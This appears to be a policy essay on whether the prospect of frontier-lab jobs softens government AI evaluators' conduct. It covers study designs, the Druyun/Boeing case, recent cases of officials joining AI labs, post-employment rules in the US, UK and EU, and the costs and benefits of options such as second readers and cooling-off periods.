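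The survey experiment needs fewer people because it doesn't depend on who leaves. With 150 officials split evenly between the two versions and one decision each, the smallest detectable gap is 23 percentage points. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.2, it is 12 points. If each official judged five cases with a lab job in mind and five without, the smallest detectable gap would fall to between 6 and 7 points. But officials who saw both versions would be more likely to guess the study's purpose and behave accordingly.

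### Mistakes that would spoil the result

The most common mistake is to study only the officials who moved to a lab. Suppose that 18 of 30 officials who later joined a lab had given a company extra time before publication. That rate of 60 per cent doesn't show that they were more lenient than their colleagues if 72 of the 120 officials who stayed did the same.

Knowing who left can also affect how a researcher reads the evidence. "The safeguards showed some weaknesses" is easy to score as evasive when the author now works for the lab, and as properly cautious when the author is still in government. Scorers should not know who wrote the texts, and the researcher should lock the scores before matching them to later jobs. At least two people should score each text independently. Even unbiased errors make real differences look smaller. If scorers get one decision in ten wrong in each direction,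 a real gap of 10 points will look like 8. If they get one in five wrong, it will look like 6.

A researcher may mistake government policy for one official's choice. For example, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and CIO Dive reported that their terms had changed to reflect directives from CAISI, the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. If those terms turn out to be gentler than the earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, the official who negotiated them may have had no say in the change. Comparing officials who worked under the same instructions at the same time would address this problem.

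Five outcomes and six designs give 30 possible comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, one or two of them would look significant by chance even if no official had softened their conduct. A researcher should therefore name one main outcome and one main comparison in advance, and publish the other results whatever they are.

Finally, a finding of no softening is evidence that officials did not soften only if the study could have detected it. If the study of 150 officials with one decision each found no difference, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 20 points milder to 20 points stricter, which includes the effect found among patent examiners and an equal effect in the opposite direction. With ten independent decisions each, the interval would narrow to about 6 points either way, and a result of zero would rule out an effect as large as the one among patent examiners.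 If decisions by the same official had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to nearly 11 points either way, and a result of zero would no longer rule out that effect.

The same caution applies to missing documents. An agency may withhold a draft to protect a lab or to keep instructions for a cyberattack from spreading. A researcher who counts every refusal as evidence of softening will find it in the agencies with the most secret work, whether or not it occurred.

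## Examining the case of a single official

A study of 150 officials might show that people with good prospects at a lab tend to treat it more gently, but it could not show whether any particular official had done so. Journalists, inspectors and parliamentary committees usually start with one person who has taken one job. They can examine such a case in five steps:

1. Find out when the official and the company first discussed a job, when the official withdrew from decisions about the company, and when the official left.
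2. List every decision by the official that affected the company, including those that went against it.
3. Compare these with the official's decisions on rival companies, and with what colleagues advised before the official stepped in.
4. Check whether the official's treatment of the company changed after the first contact.
5. Write down the strongest innocent explanation, and look for evidence that would tell it apart from softening.

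The list of decisions has to be complete before anyone judges them, because an investigator who starts with one suspicious decision will probably find a way to connect it to the job. Finding no change after the official's first contact with a lab is good evidence in the official's favour, but it is not conclusive, since softening can begin before any contact.

### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

The case of Darleen Druyun, who went to prison over her dealings with Boeing, suggests how much evidence it takes to prove softening. She was the US Air Force's senior career procurement official from 1993 to 2002. In her last year she oversaw negotiations to lease 100 tanker aircraft from Boeing for about $20 billion. Michael Sears, Boeing's chief financial officer, pleaded guilty to helping her illegally negotiate a job at the company, and accepted a statement of facts in which the U.S. Department of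 Justice (2004) set out the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2000 | Boeing hires Druyun's daughter and the daughter's boyfriend after Druyun asks it to |
| 13 August 2002 | Druyun tells Sears she may retire; he says he would like to talk about a job, and she says she must finish some Boeing work first |
| 26 August | She recuses herself from matters involving Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main rival |
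| 3–23 September | Her daughter e-mails Sears about the kind of post she wants |
| 17 October | Druyun and Sears meet secretly at Orlando airport and discuss a post |
| 22 October | She attends a Pentagon meeting on a fair price for the tankers |
| 5 November | She recuses herself from Boeing matters |
| 15 November | She retires |
| 2 January 2003 | She starts work at Boeing |

Druyun knew the rules. She had recused herself from Lockheed matters within a week of telling her supervisor that she would retire. At Orlando she told Sears that they should not be discussing a job, because she had not recused herself from Boeing matters. They discussed one anyway, including the salary and signing bonus. The next day Sears wrote to colleagues about a "non-meeting" and recommended offering $250,000 a year plus a $50,000 signing bonus. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*,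 that was more than double her Air Force pay.

Much of the evidence came from Boeing's own files. In 2003, when the press began asking about her appointment, Druyun e-mailed Sears a false account that put their first conversation about a job on 5 November, after her recusal, and he agreed to support it. That October he told the company's lawyers about Orlando only after they had shown him his calendar and his e-mail about the "non-meeting". Boeing (2004) stressed that it had dismissed both of them and reported the matter voluntarily, though the Pentagon's inspector general had already served it with a subpoena. Druyun's own records were much weaker evidence, since she gave the government a personal notebook that she had altered to support her story, according to Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004). Likewise, the best evidence of when a lab first approached an official is probably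 in the lab's recruiting e-mails.

None of this proves that the prospect of a job softened Druyun's conduct. The law she broke forbids officials to take a substantial part in a matter that financially affects a company with which they are negotiating a job, and an official can break it while bargaining hard with that company. When she first pleaded guilty, in April 2004, she admitted the conflict of interest but maintained that she had always acted in the government's interest. She changed her account after failing a polygraph test that her plea agreement required.

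In October 2004 Darleen Druyun admitted that she had agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate. Jablonski, in *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*, reported that she had meant it as a "parting gift" to Boeing and a way to ingratiate herself with her future employer. She also admitted giving Boeing a competitor's pricing data. Branstetter (2005), in *Darleen Druyun*, described the other deals that she said her relatives' jobs had influenced: a settlement of about $412 million over the C-17 transport aircraft in 2000, a $4 billion contract awarded to Boeing in 2001 to modernise the C-130's electronics, and a $100 million payment for NATO's radar aircraft in 2002.

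Confessions deserve some caution, since a defendant awaiting sentence has reasons to satisfy the prosecutors. For the C-130 contract, however, *Lockheed Martin Aeronautics Company* (2005), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), provides independent evidence. The GAO hears complaints from losing bidders, and three complained after Druyun's admissions became public. The Air Force replied that there was no evidence she had influenced the team evaluating the bids.

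GAO held a three-day hearing and compared the team's ratings before and after its meetings with Druyun. In December 2000 she questioned whether a part of Boeing's bid that the team had rated "green" (acceptable) should be "blue" (exceptional), and the team later raised it. When she questioned a "low" risk rating for Lockheed, the team changed it to "moderate" without changing its list of strengths and weaknesses. Near the end, the team wrote that Boeing's approach to one task "tends to induce problems". Druyun had them replace this with "Boeing will work out details post award", although Boeing had not changed its bid.

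Druyun dismissed part of BAE's bid as a "non-starter" but raised no objection to a part of Boeing's that GAO thought was similar. The strongest innocent explanation is that she was hard on everyone. Witnesses described her as demanding and sarcastic, and one said that she "questioned everything". But a reviewer who was merely tough should have treated similar proposals alike.

She chose Boeing for this contract in June 2001, more than a year before she told Sears that she might retire. An investigator who dated the first contact to August 2002 would have put the C-130 decision in the "before" period and used it as an example of her normal conduct. Step one should therefore also record the dates of any favours to the official's family and any earlier hints about a job.

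In *Air Force Procurement*, Gordon (2005) described a second complaint that GAO upheld. The Air Force had dropped most of its requirements for hitting moving targets from a competition for a small bomb. Evaluators had considered Lockheed strong in this area and Boeing weak, and Boeing won the competition. GAO found that Druyun had been closely involved in the decisions that led to the change.

Even in this case, nobody determined what an unbiased official would have decided. GAO could not tell which of the four C-130 bids should have won, partly because the contracting officer had told evaluators to delete comments that might become "protest fodder". GAO upheld the complaints because, once an official's bias is established, the agency must show that it did no harm. It would be unfair to apply that rule to an AI policy official whose bias nobody has established.

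The Pentagon also reviewed the rest of Druyun's career. For *The Druyun Study* (2005), a team of 40 examined 407 decisions and about 8,000 documents, leaving out contracts already under investigation. The team had hoped to look for statistical patterns but found too few decisions of any one kind, with only about 50 choices between bidders. Even if Boeing had competed in all 50, half before the first contact and half after, its success rate would have had to rise by about 40 percentage points, for example from 30 to 70 per cent, before a reviewer could count on detecting the change. For a single official, comparing successive drafts of the same decision is usually more informative than counting wins.

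The team found eight more decisions that needed investigation, only four of which involved Boeing. According to POGO's *Druyun's Impact Wider Than Previously Thought*, the inspector general later found that Druyun had not adequately documented the reasons for one of the other four, a 1999 award to Lockheed. Irregular decisions are therefore weak evidence of favouritism unless they disproportionately benefit the future employer. Lockheed is an imperfect comparison, though, because Druyun verbally accepted a job there the day before she met Sears in Orlando. Investigators would have the same difficulty finding a comparison for an AI official whom several labs wanted to hire.

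### Rishi Sunak and Anthropic

No public case involving a frontier lab comes close to meeting this standard of proof. The best documented case is Rishi Sunak's paid, part-time post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, covered in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The committee, which then advised former ministers on new jobs, wrote to him in September 2025, 14 months after he stopped being prime minister.

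The committee considered whether the job could reasonably look like a reward for the official's decisions in office, and whether he might bring Anthropic privileged information or give it unfair access to the government. Only the first question concerns whether the prospect of a job softened his conduct. The committee thought that time and a change of government had made his information less valuable, though it could not be sure that all of it was obsolete. To prevent unfair access, it told him not to lobby or contact the government on Anthropic's behalf until two years after he left office.

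Applying that test, the committee concluded that the job could not reasonably be seen as a reward. The table lists the main facts it had and who vouched for them.

| Fact | Who vouched for it |
|---|---|
| Sunak made no decisions specific to Anthropic | Sunak and the Cabinet Office |
| He had no one-to-one meetings with the company | Sunak and the Cabinet Office |
| He met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a roundtable in May 2023 | Sunak, and a government announcement |
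| The government's agreements with Anthropic came after he left | The Cabinet Office |
| Anthropic contacted him after he stopped leading the opposition | Sunak |
| The job involves no lobbying of the British government | Sunak and Anthropic |

The date of first contact matters most to the case procedure, and the committee had only Sunak's word for it. There is no reason to doubt him, but Anthropic could easily have confirmed the date, and the committee recorded only the company's assurances about his future role. The Cabinet Office could check official diaries and decisions but not private conversations. In the body of the letter, the committee wrote that the Cabinet Office was "not aware" of any decisions specific to Anthropic. In the annex, it wrote that the department had confirmed he made none, which is a stronger claim than a department can easily support.

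A bigger limitation is that the committee based its reasoning only on decisions about Anthropic, although it accepted that some of Sunak's wider policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic. Those policies applied to every lab, so they would have to be compared with what civil servants advised him to do, and the committee did not report any of that advice.

Sunak's government published its "pro-innovation" white paper on AI in March 2023, two months before the roundtable, so its friendly approach to the industry predates his first recorded meeting with Anthropic. In November 2023 he announced the institute that became AISI, which seems unlikely to have been a favour to the labs.

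Sunak's job at Anthropic has a strong innocent explanation. He had worked in finance for 14 years, studied at Stanford and treated technology as central to economic growth, so he and Anthropic may have suited each other. He also told the committee he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up, which would remove most of the financial motive. The committee's conclusion is reasonable on these facts, and nobody has shown any wrongdoing. But the committee was judging whether the job could look like a reward, and did not examine whether the prospect of such a job had influenced his policies.

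### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford held his public post and his lab job at the same time. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, since its founding, and he wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers, so he chaired one of his new employer's customers.

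The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Parliament that officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, and assessed whether he could stay at ARIA. In August the department agreed safeguards under which Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and the company would not receive ARIA's confidential information in a form it could exploit. Anthropic said that Clifford took no part in its commercial discussions with ARIA and could not see them, because ARIA's executives handled them separately with outside lawyers.

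The appointment became public on 2 September. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the overlap a clear conflict of interest. In a letter to the government, she asked whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford decided on 6 September to step down, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out, but he insisted nobody had asked him to resign, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*.

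He agreed to remain as chair until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For those two months the department added stricter safeguards, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic and fortnightly reports on how the arrangements were working.

MPs objected mainly to what might happen while Clifford held both posts. The campaigner Tom Darling gives the most concrete version of the concern in the openDemocracy article. ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British start-ups that Anthropic might want to buy, and recusal from Anthropic's own business would not prevent that. This is a serious argument against the dual role, but it is not evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic before he took the job. His resignation is not evidence of that either, since it followed criticism of the overlap.

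A test for softening would examine Clifford's decisions after a job at Anthropic became a real possibility and before the safeguards took effect. That period ends in August, but its start date is unknown. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked when Clifford had told the government about the job, what criteria the department had applied, and whether it would publish its assessment. McDonald named the code of conduct that officials had followed, but did not enclose the assessment or say when Clifford and Anthropic had begun to talk.

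Records are also missing on when ARIA signed the licence, who chose the supplier, and whether Clifford had any say. The investigator could compare the licence with those ARIA signed with other providers. If Anthropic got a higher price or a longer term for a similar service, the investigator could check whether ARIA's staff had advised against those terms. If the terms were similar and the executives had settled them without Clifford, there would be little reason to suspect favouritism.

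That may well be what happened. An agency that funds research ordinarily needs leading AI models, and buying from several companies is a natural way to get them. Officials also knew about Clifford's plans a month before the public did. The Next Web reported that nobody had alleged impropriety and that there was no evidence of any.

### Dan Driscoll and OpenAI

Much less is public about Dan Driscoll, the former Secretary of the Army. Carter (2026), in *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*, reported that OpenAI had created a new role for him focused on using AI to strengthen national security. Neither he nor the company appears to have published the date of their first contact. There is no public list of his decisions that affected OpenAI, and nobody has shown that he did anything wrong.

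OpenAI could have approached Driscoll, agreed terms and announced the appointment in the two months after he left office, but the conversation could also have begun while he was still in office. Because the post was new, he could not have seen it advertised, but a minister who works with technology companies might expect some kind of offer. The innocent explanation is that OpenAI wanted someone who understood the armed forces, and Driscoll had recently become available.

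Investigators could make progress with records that probably already exist. American law requires senior officials who file public financial disclosures to notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job. If Driscoll filed such a notice about OpenAI, investigators could use its date to identify which of his decisions to examine most closely and to check whether he recused himself in time. If he had no reason to file one, any negotiations began after he left.

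An investigator would search the Army's contracts for purchases or trials of AI systems in which OpenAI competed with other labs, then check whether Driscoll took part in any of those decisions. He may not have, because Army secretaries set budgets and priorities but leave most purchases to procurement staff. If he did intervene, the investigator would compare the staff's recommendation before he saw it with the version he approved.

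## Choosing rules that reduce the incentive

The legal duty that could supply a date in Dan Driscoll's case begins only when an official starts negotiating for a job, and nearly all current rules on later employment start then or later. But the prospect of a lab job can affect an official's conduct for years before anyone mentions one. Measures that cover those earlier years mostly apply to officials' decisions rather than their careers, and they also harm recruitment less.

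### American rules, from the first approach onwards

The earliest duty comes from federal ethics regulations on seeking employment. An official who sends a lab a CV, or answers a lab's approach with anything short of a refusal, must stay out of matters that would directly affect the lab's finances. Asking to talk later does not count as refusing. If the official sent the CV unprompted and hears nothing for two months, the duty ends.

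Section 208 of Title 18, the law that Darleen Druyun broke, makes it a crime for officials to take part in matters that affect the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job. The ban extends to general rules if they affect a small, identifiable group of companies, as a rule for frontier labs would. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires officials to notify an ethics office within three business days of starting such negotiations, but only if they are senior enough to file public financial disclosures. That probably leaves out most model testers.

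Officials who buy AI systems face tighter rules. A statute reprinted by Open Casebook requires agencies to keep these officials' written reports of job contacts with bidders for at least two years and release them on request. An official who played a leading part in awarding a company a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from that company for a year, unless the job is in a division that makes different products. This is one of the few American rules that limit pay itself. The rule would not cover CAISI's testing agreements, because the government is not buying anything.

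Section 207(a) forbids former officials from "switching sides". Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* (2019) describes a lifetime ban on representing anyone before the government in a specific case that the official worked on personally, and a two-year ban for other cases that were under the official's responsibility. A former CAISI tester could therefore never argue a lab's side to the government about a test that he or she had run, but could still tell the lab's staff what to argue. The bans cover only cases with specific parties, so an official who had drafted a general rule could lobby on it unless the one-year contact ban in section 207(c) applied.

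Recent presidents have also made political appointees sign an ethics pledge. Joe Biden's pledge barred senior appointees for a year from helping others behind the scenes with lobbying they could not do themselves. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Federal Register, 2025). According to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*, he did not issue his own pledge, though he had in his first term. He had also promised to ban federal employees from taking jobs at companies they regulated. In February 2026, PolitiFact rated that promise "Stalled" and found that nothing had replaced Biden's rules.

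### British and European rules

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require ministers and civil servants to get advice or approval before taking certain outside jobs. Either may come with a waiting period or conditions, such as the lobbying ban placed on Rishi Sunak. The rules apply to senior civil servants for two years after their last day of paid service, according to *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*. For lower grades, which presumably include most AISI testers, the usual period is one year and the department decides.

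On 13 October 2025, the government closed the committee that had written to Sunak. *ACOBA's closure* (2025) directs former ministers to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and former officials to the Civil Service Commission. *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports that the committee's final chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that restructuring alone would not be enough. She wanted simpler, stronger rules and more commitment from departments.

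Punishment is still weak. The government had said it would ask former ministers to repay their severance if they seriously broke the job rules, and on the day the committee closed, the Cabinet Office minister, Thomas-Symonds (2025), announced a new ministerial code that changed the rules on severance pay. A cabinet minister's severance is about £17,000, which is small compared with a lab's pay. In July 2026 the new Ethics and Integrity Commission urged the Cabinet Office to explore sanctions, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). The Civil Service Commission published its first audit of how departments handle applications in September, and a review of the rules for senior officials and advisers on 17 November. The review contains recommendations, so the October 2025 rules still apply until ministers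 change them.

Staff at the EU's AI Office come under the Staff Regulations, which apply by analogy to the contract staff who do much of its technical work. While in post, they must report any personal interest that could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, they must tell the Commission before taking a job. If the job relates to their last three years' work and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can attach conditions or forbid it. If the Commission doesn't respond within 30 working days, it is taken to have consented. Senior officials also may not lobby their former colleagues about matters they handled for 12 months after leaving.

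The European rules are stricter on paper than the American ones because they include the power to forbid a job. The duty to report a personal interest is also worded broadly enough that it could apply before any job talks begin. But it mentions family and financial interests, not career hopes, and few officials would report hoping for a job at a lab that had not yet encouraged them.

### What the rules miss

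An example in the American regulations shows that the incentive can arise before the rules restrict an official. An outsider praises an official's work and asks her to call if she ever wants to leave government. She replies that she is happy in her job but will remember his interest if she decides to go. The regulations treat this as a rejection, so she can keep working on matters that affect him, even though she now knows he may have a job for her and has let him know she might be interested later.

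Requiring recusal after every friendly remark from a lab would be unworkable, because testers in a small field meet lab staff constantly and a testing body would have nobody left to run its tests. But recusal rules that apply only once job talks begin can leave most of an official's service uncovered. If an official serves three years and begins talks two months before leaving, the rules cover less than 6 per cent of that time.

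Recusal also gives officials a reason to postpone job talks. A tester who withdraws from all work on one lab in effect tells their manager that they may be leaving. It is easier to finish the report and then contact the lab, which is legal but leaves the incentive to go easy on the lab in place throughout the work.

The rules that apply after officials leave have a different weakness, since most of them limit contact with government but don't restrict the job or the pay. City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* reported that Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, became Anthropic's external affairs chief under a two-year lobbying ban. The ban restricted what he could do for the company but did not stop it from hiring him. A similar ban would barely affect a model tester, who would rarely lobby anyone.

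The District of Columbia's bar already has a broader rule, which Open Casebook also reprints. It forbids a former government lawyer to accept any work connected with a matter that he or she handled in office, including advice behind the scenes. Colleagues at the new firm may take the case if the firm keeps the lawyer away from it and gives the lawyer no share of the fee. A similar rule for testers would stop them from helping a lab respond to a report they had written. Because they could still do the rest of the job, the rule would deter few recruits, but it would also barely reduce the value of the job.

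### Comparing the options

A rule can reduce the value of a lab job or how much leniency improves an official's chance of getting one. It can also give the official less room to be lenient or make leniency easier to detect.

| Option | What it changes | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer cooling-off period | Value of the job, sometimes the chance of an offer | Delays the gain more than it removes it | Fewer recruits |
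| Paid leave between jobs | Discretion in the last months | Does nothing about earlier years | Salaries for people who are not working |
| Limits on accepting equity | Value of the job | Labs can pay cash instead | Fewer recruits, hard enforcement |
| Higher public pay | Value of the job | The gap is too wide to close | Large and permanent budget |
| Two-person sign-off | Discretion | Both people may want the same job | Staff time and slower reports |
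| Publishing test results | Chance of detection | Cannot show tests that nobody ran | Security risks, friction with labs |
| Registers of talks and later jobs | Chance of detection | Cannot record hope | Privacy |

**Cooling-off periods** of a year do little to reduce a large gain. The official in the earlier middle case gains $1.24 million from four years at a lab. Waiting a year on the equivalent of a government salary would reduce that to $1.12 million, or 9 per cent less, and waiting a year with no income would reduce it by 18 per cent. Those figures assume that the lab keeps the offer open. A lab might do that for a researcher with rare skills but not for a policy adviser whose contacts were losing their value, so a ban on employment would affect advisers more. Bans that only restrict contact do even less, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model predicted very small effects from lengthening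 such a ban.

**Paid leave** makes a waiting period fairer to officials, and it can also take them off sensitive decisions before they change jobs. Katic and Kim found that crop approvals were faster just before officials moved to the companies concerned. If testers could take leave on full pay as soon as talks with a lab became serious, they would have less reason to hide the talks. The government would have to cap the leave at a few months, or staff could use job talks to get a long holiday.

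**Limits on equity** would cut the middle-case gain from $1.24 million to about $285,000 by removing the $2 million grant, but the lab could restore the gain by paying a higher salary or a cash bonus. The limit would then remove only the official's stake in the lab's share price, which matters for a minister deciding on export controls but hardly for a tester.

Governments also have trouble enforcing conditions on former officials. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, has proposed writing the restrictions into civil servants' contracts, so that both sides know them in advance. An equity limit would need a similar contract term, agreed before the official took the post.

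**Higher public pay** is the only option on the list that both reduces the incentive and helps recruitment, but it is expensive for what it achieves. A raise of $100,000 would cut the middle-case gain by 15 per cent, and giving it to 150 people would cost $15 million a year. Better pay also gives officials more to lose if they get caught doing favours, which this calculation leaves out.

**Two-person sign-off** applies to the decision itself, so it works whether or not anyone has mentioned a job. But it can become a formality, as it mostly did at the US patent office. The second reader needs time to examine the evidence and should have no reason to want the report finished quickly. Ideally, the reader would also have little prospect of a lab job, like a scientist near retirement or an academic on leave.

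**Publishing the underlying results** would let outsiders check whether a mildly worded finding matched the measurements. A testing body cannot publish instructions for a cyberattack, but it can often publish scores, the number of attempts and the hours spent on each test. Where even those figures are too sensitive, it could show the full results to a partner body abroad. Publication might also strengthen the rewards for good work, because a tester with a visible record of accurate findings, like the analysts at Moody's, would depend less on any one employer's goodwill.

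**Registers** already exist in part. British departments publish a departing senior civil servant's old role, leaving date and new employer, along with any waiting period or conditions. Crown Commercial Service's *CCS business appointment rules advice, April 2025 to March 2026* shows the format, although it had no decisions to report that year. Such lists omit most junior staff and don't record when job talks began. A register of job talks could supply those dates if it stayed confidential while the official was in post, since publishing failed applications would embarrass people and discourage honest entries. An inspector could use the dates to decide which of the official's decisions to check.

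None of these options directly changes what labs want in a recruit, but a testing body can make it harder for labs to know whom to reward. If one office sends all comments to the lab and never names who made them, a tester gains less by being lenient. The tester also gains less by being rigorous, so anonymity would weaken the schooling effect too.

### Who stops applying

Restricting officials' later jobs also changes who takes public posts. In 1977 the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs warned, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, that overly strict rules hurt the government's ability to attract and keep able people. Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible for Britain's rules, said the old system was "too slow and puts people off government roles", as Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup* reported. Neither statement included an estimate of how many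 people the rules deterred.

The best recent figures concern politicians. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (January 2026), Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues studied laws that make former state legislators wait, usually for one year, before lobbying. States passed these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare elections before and after each law with elections in states that had not yet passed one or never did. The main results come from 18 states that passed laws in 1998 or later.

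The laws did delay lobbying. The share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving fell by 3.9 percentage points, from about 6 per cent. Over a longer period, the estimated drop was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Many of those who held off in the first year may therefore have registered later.

The lobbying laws reduced the number of new candidates in the average race by 0.14, or about 15 per cent, from 0.92. Sitting legislators became more likely to stand again, by 3.7 percentage points from a base of 78 per cent. The share of races with only one candidate rose by 9.4 points from about 31 per cent.

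The people who stayed away were disproportionately moderate. The number of new independent candidates fell by 46 per cent and of new moderates by 37 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for all new candidates. The researchers think people with strong political convictions would run anyway, while others give more weight to what they can earn afterwards. They found no clear effect on candidates' quality, which they judged by education and by later runs for federal office.

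The increase in unopposed races held up in every test, but some of the other results are less secure. States often passed the laws along with other ethics reforms, although the effects were similar where they did not. When the researchers allowed for changes in term limits, the rise in legislators running for re-election shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The fall in new candidates remained significant in that test but weakened when they also controlled for salaries and campaign finance.

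Legislators also differ from model testers. They face voters, their pay is often low, and the law blocked the work that many of them hoped to do. A contact ban should deter far fewer testers, but a ban on joining a lab might deter more. The result on moderates also suggests that if a testing body closed off lab jobs, it might attract mainly people with strong convictions about AI, which could bias its reports in either direction.

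Restrictions can also have benefits. Fisman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brancaccio and Kang of officials who help cities issue bonds. After states restricted which jobs those officials could take later, the bonds became less complex, which is consistent with less influence from the banks that sell them. This is evidence that officials' decisions in office changed, which the study of legislators did not measure.

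### The case for leaving the door open

A government that tests frontier models needs people whom the labs would also hire, and it pays much less than the labs do. The prospect of a lab job later is part of what it offers them. In the middle case, that prospect is worth about $247,000. For someone who planned to serve three years, barring officials from later lab jobs would be like cutting a $200,000 salary by about $137,000 a year before tax. Many good candidates would refuse the post, starting with those who have the best alternatives.

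The people who remained might also do worse work, because a tester with no chance of a lab job loses one reason to excel. Moody's analysts became more accurate when their prospects at investment banks improved. Shepherd and You, cited by Fisman and colleagues, found that congressional staff who later became lobbyists made their members of Congress more productive while still on staff. A testing body that seldom hired from labs, or lost touch with people who had gone there, would also know less about how the newest models work.

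Testers who move to labs may do good there, because they know which safeguards failed in government tests and can fix them before the next release. Some will return to government with knowledge they couldn't have got from published papers. Supporters of barring such moves have no study showing that AI officials have softened their conduct. A dangerous flaw does as much harm when an unskilled tester misses it as when a skilled one plays it down, and a testing body short of experts would probably miss many.

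This is a persuasive argument against barring technical staff from labs. It is much weaker for ministers and senior negotiators, who are easier to replace and make decisions worth far more to a company. It also isn't an argument against second readers, published results or better records, since a tester can accept all of them and still join a lab.

### A choice for a body of 150 evaluators

Suppose a government testing body employs 150 evaluators at an average of $200,000 a year. Fifteen leave each year, five of them for frontier labs, and the body hires fifteen replacements. It completes 40 tests of lab models a year. Its director wants to reduce softening and can spend about $1 million on it.

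One option is to bar evaluators from working at frontier labs for a year after they leave, and to pay their salaries during that year. Paying five leavers would cost $1 million. The value of a lab job to an evaluator would fall by 9 per cent. If softening a report raised the chance of an offer by two percentage points, it would be worth about $22,500 instead of $24,700, a difference that is unlikely to change many decisions.

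The ban could shrink the staff or leave it about the same size. If hiring fell by 15 per cent, as the number of new candidates did in Fisman and colleagues' study, the body would take on about 13 people a year and eventually shrink to 127. But if the rate of leaving also fell by a sixth, in line with their finding on sitting legislators who stood again, the staff would stay at roughly 150. That second finding is less secure, so the director should plan for a smaller staff.

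The other choice is to let officials take lab jobs and check their decisions. A second reader, with access to the raw results and every draft, would spend five working days on each test. This would take 200 days a year, or about one full-time post. Another person could keep the drafts and dates and run a confidential register of job talks. The two posts would cost about $400,000. Three months' paid leave for each of the five people going to labs would add $250,000, for a total of $650,000.

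If the second reader corrected half of the softened reports, half as many would reach the lab, and the evaluator's expected gain would fall from $24,700 to about $12,300. The same reduction through pay would require a raise of $325,000 for every evaluator, or nearly $49 million a year.

Nobody knows whether a second reader would catch half of the softened reports. But a reader who caught only one in ten would still reduce the incentive slightly more than the year's ban, at a lower cost and with less risk to recruitment. The director can measure how often readers catch softening by occasionally giving them an old report with one finding toned down. Assigning readers to reports at random would also let the director compare how strict the readers are.

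The director should therefore choose the second reader. Evaluators should also record their planned tests in advance, so that the reader can ask about any they drop. The few managers who negotiate access agreements with labs need a separate rule, because no reader can tell from a signed agreement what a tougher negotiator would have obtained. For these managers, a paid one-year wait before joining a lab may be worth the cost. If one of them left for a lab each year, the rule would cost $200,000 a year, which still fits within the budget.
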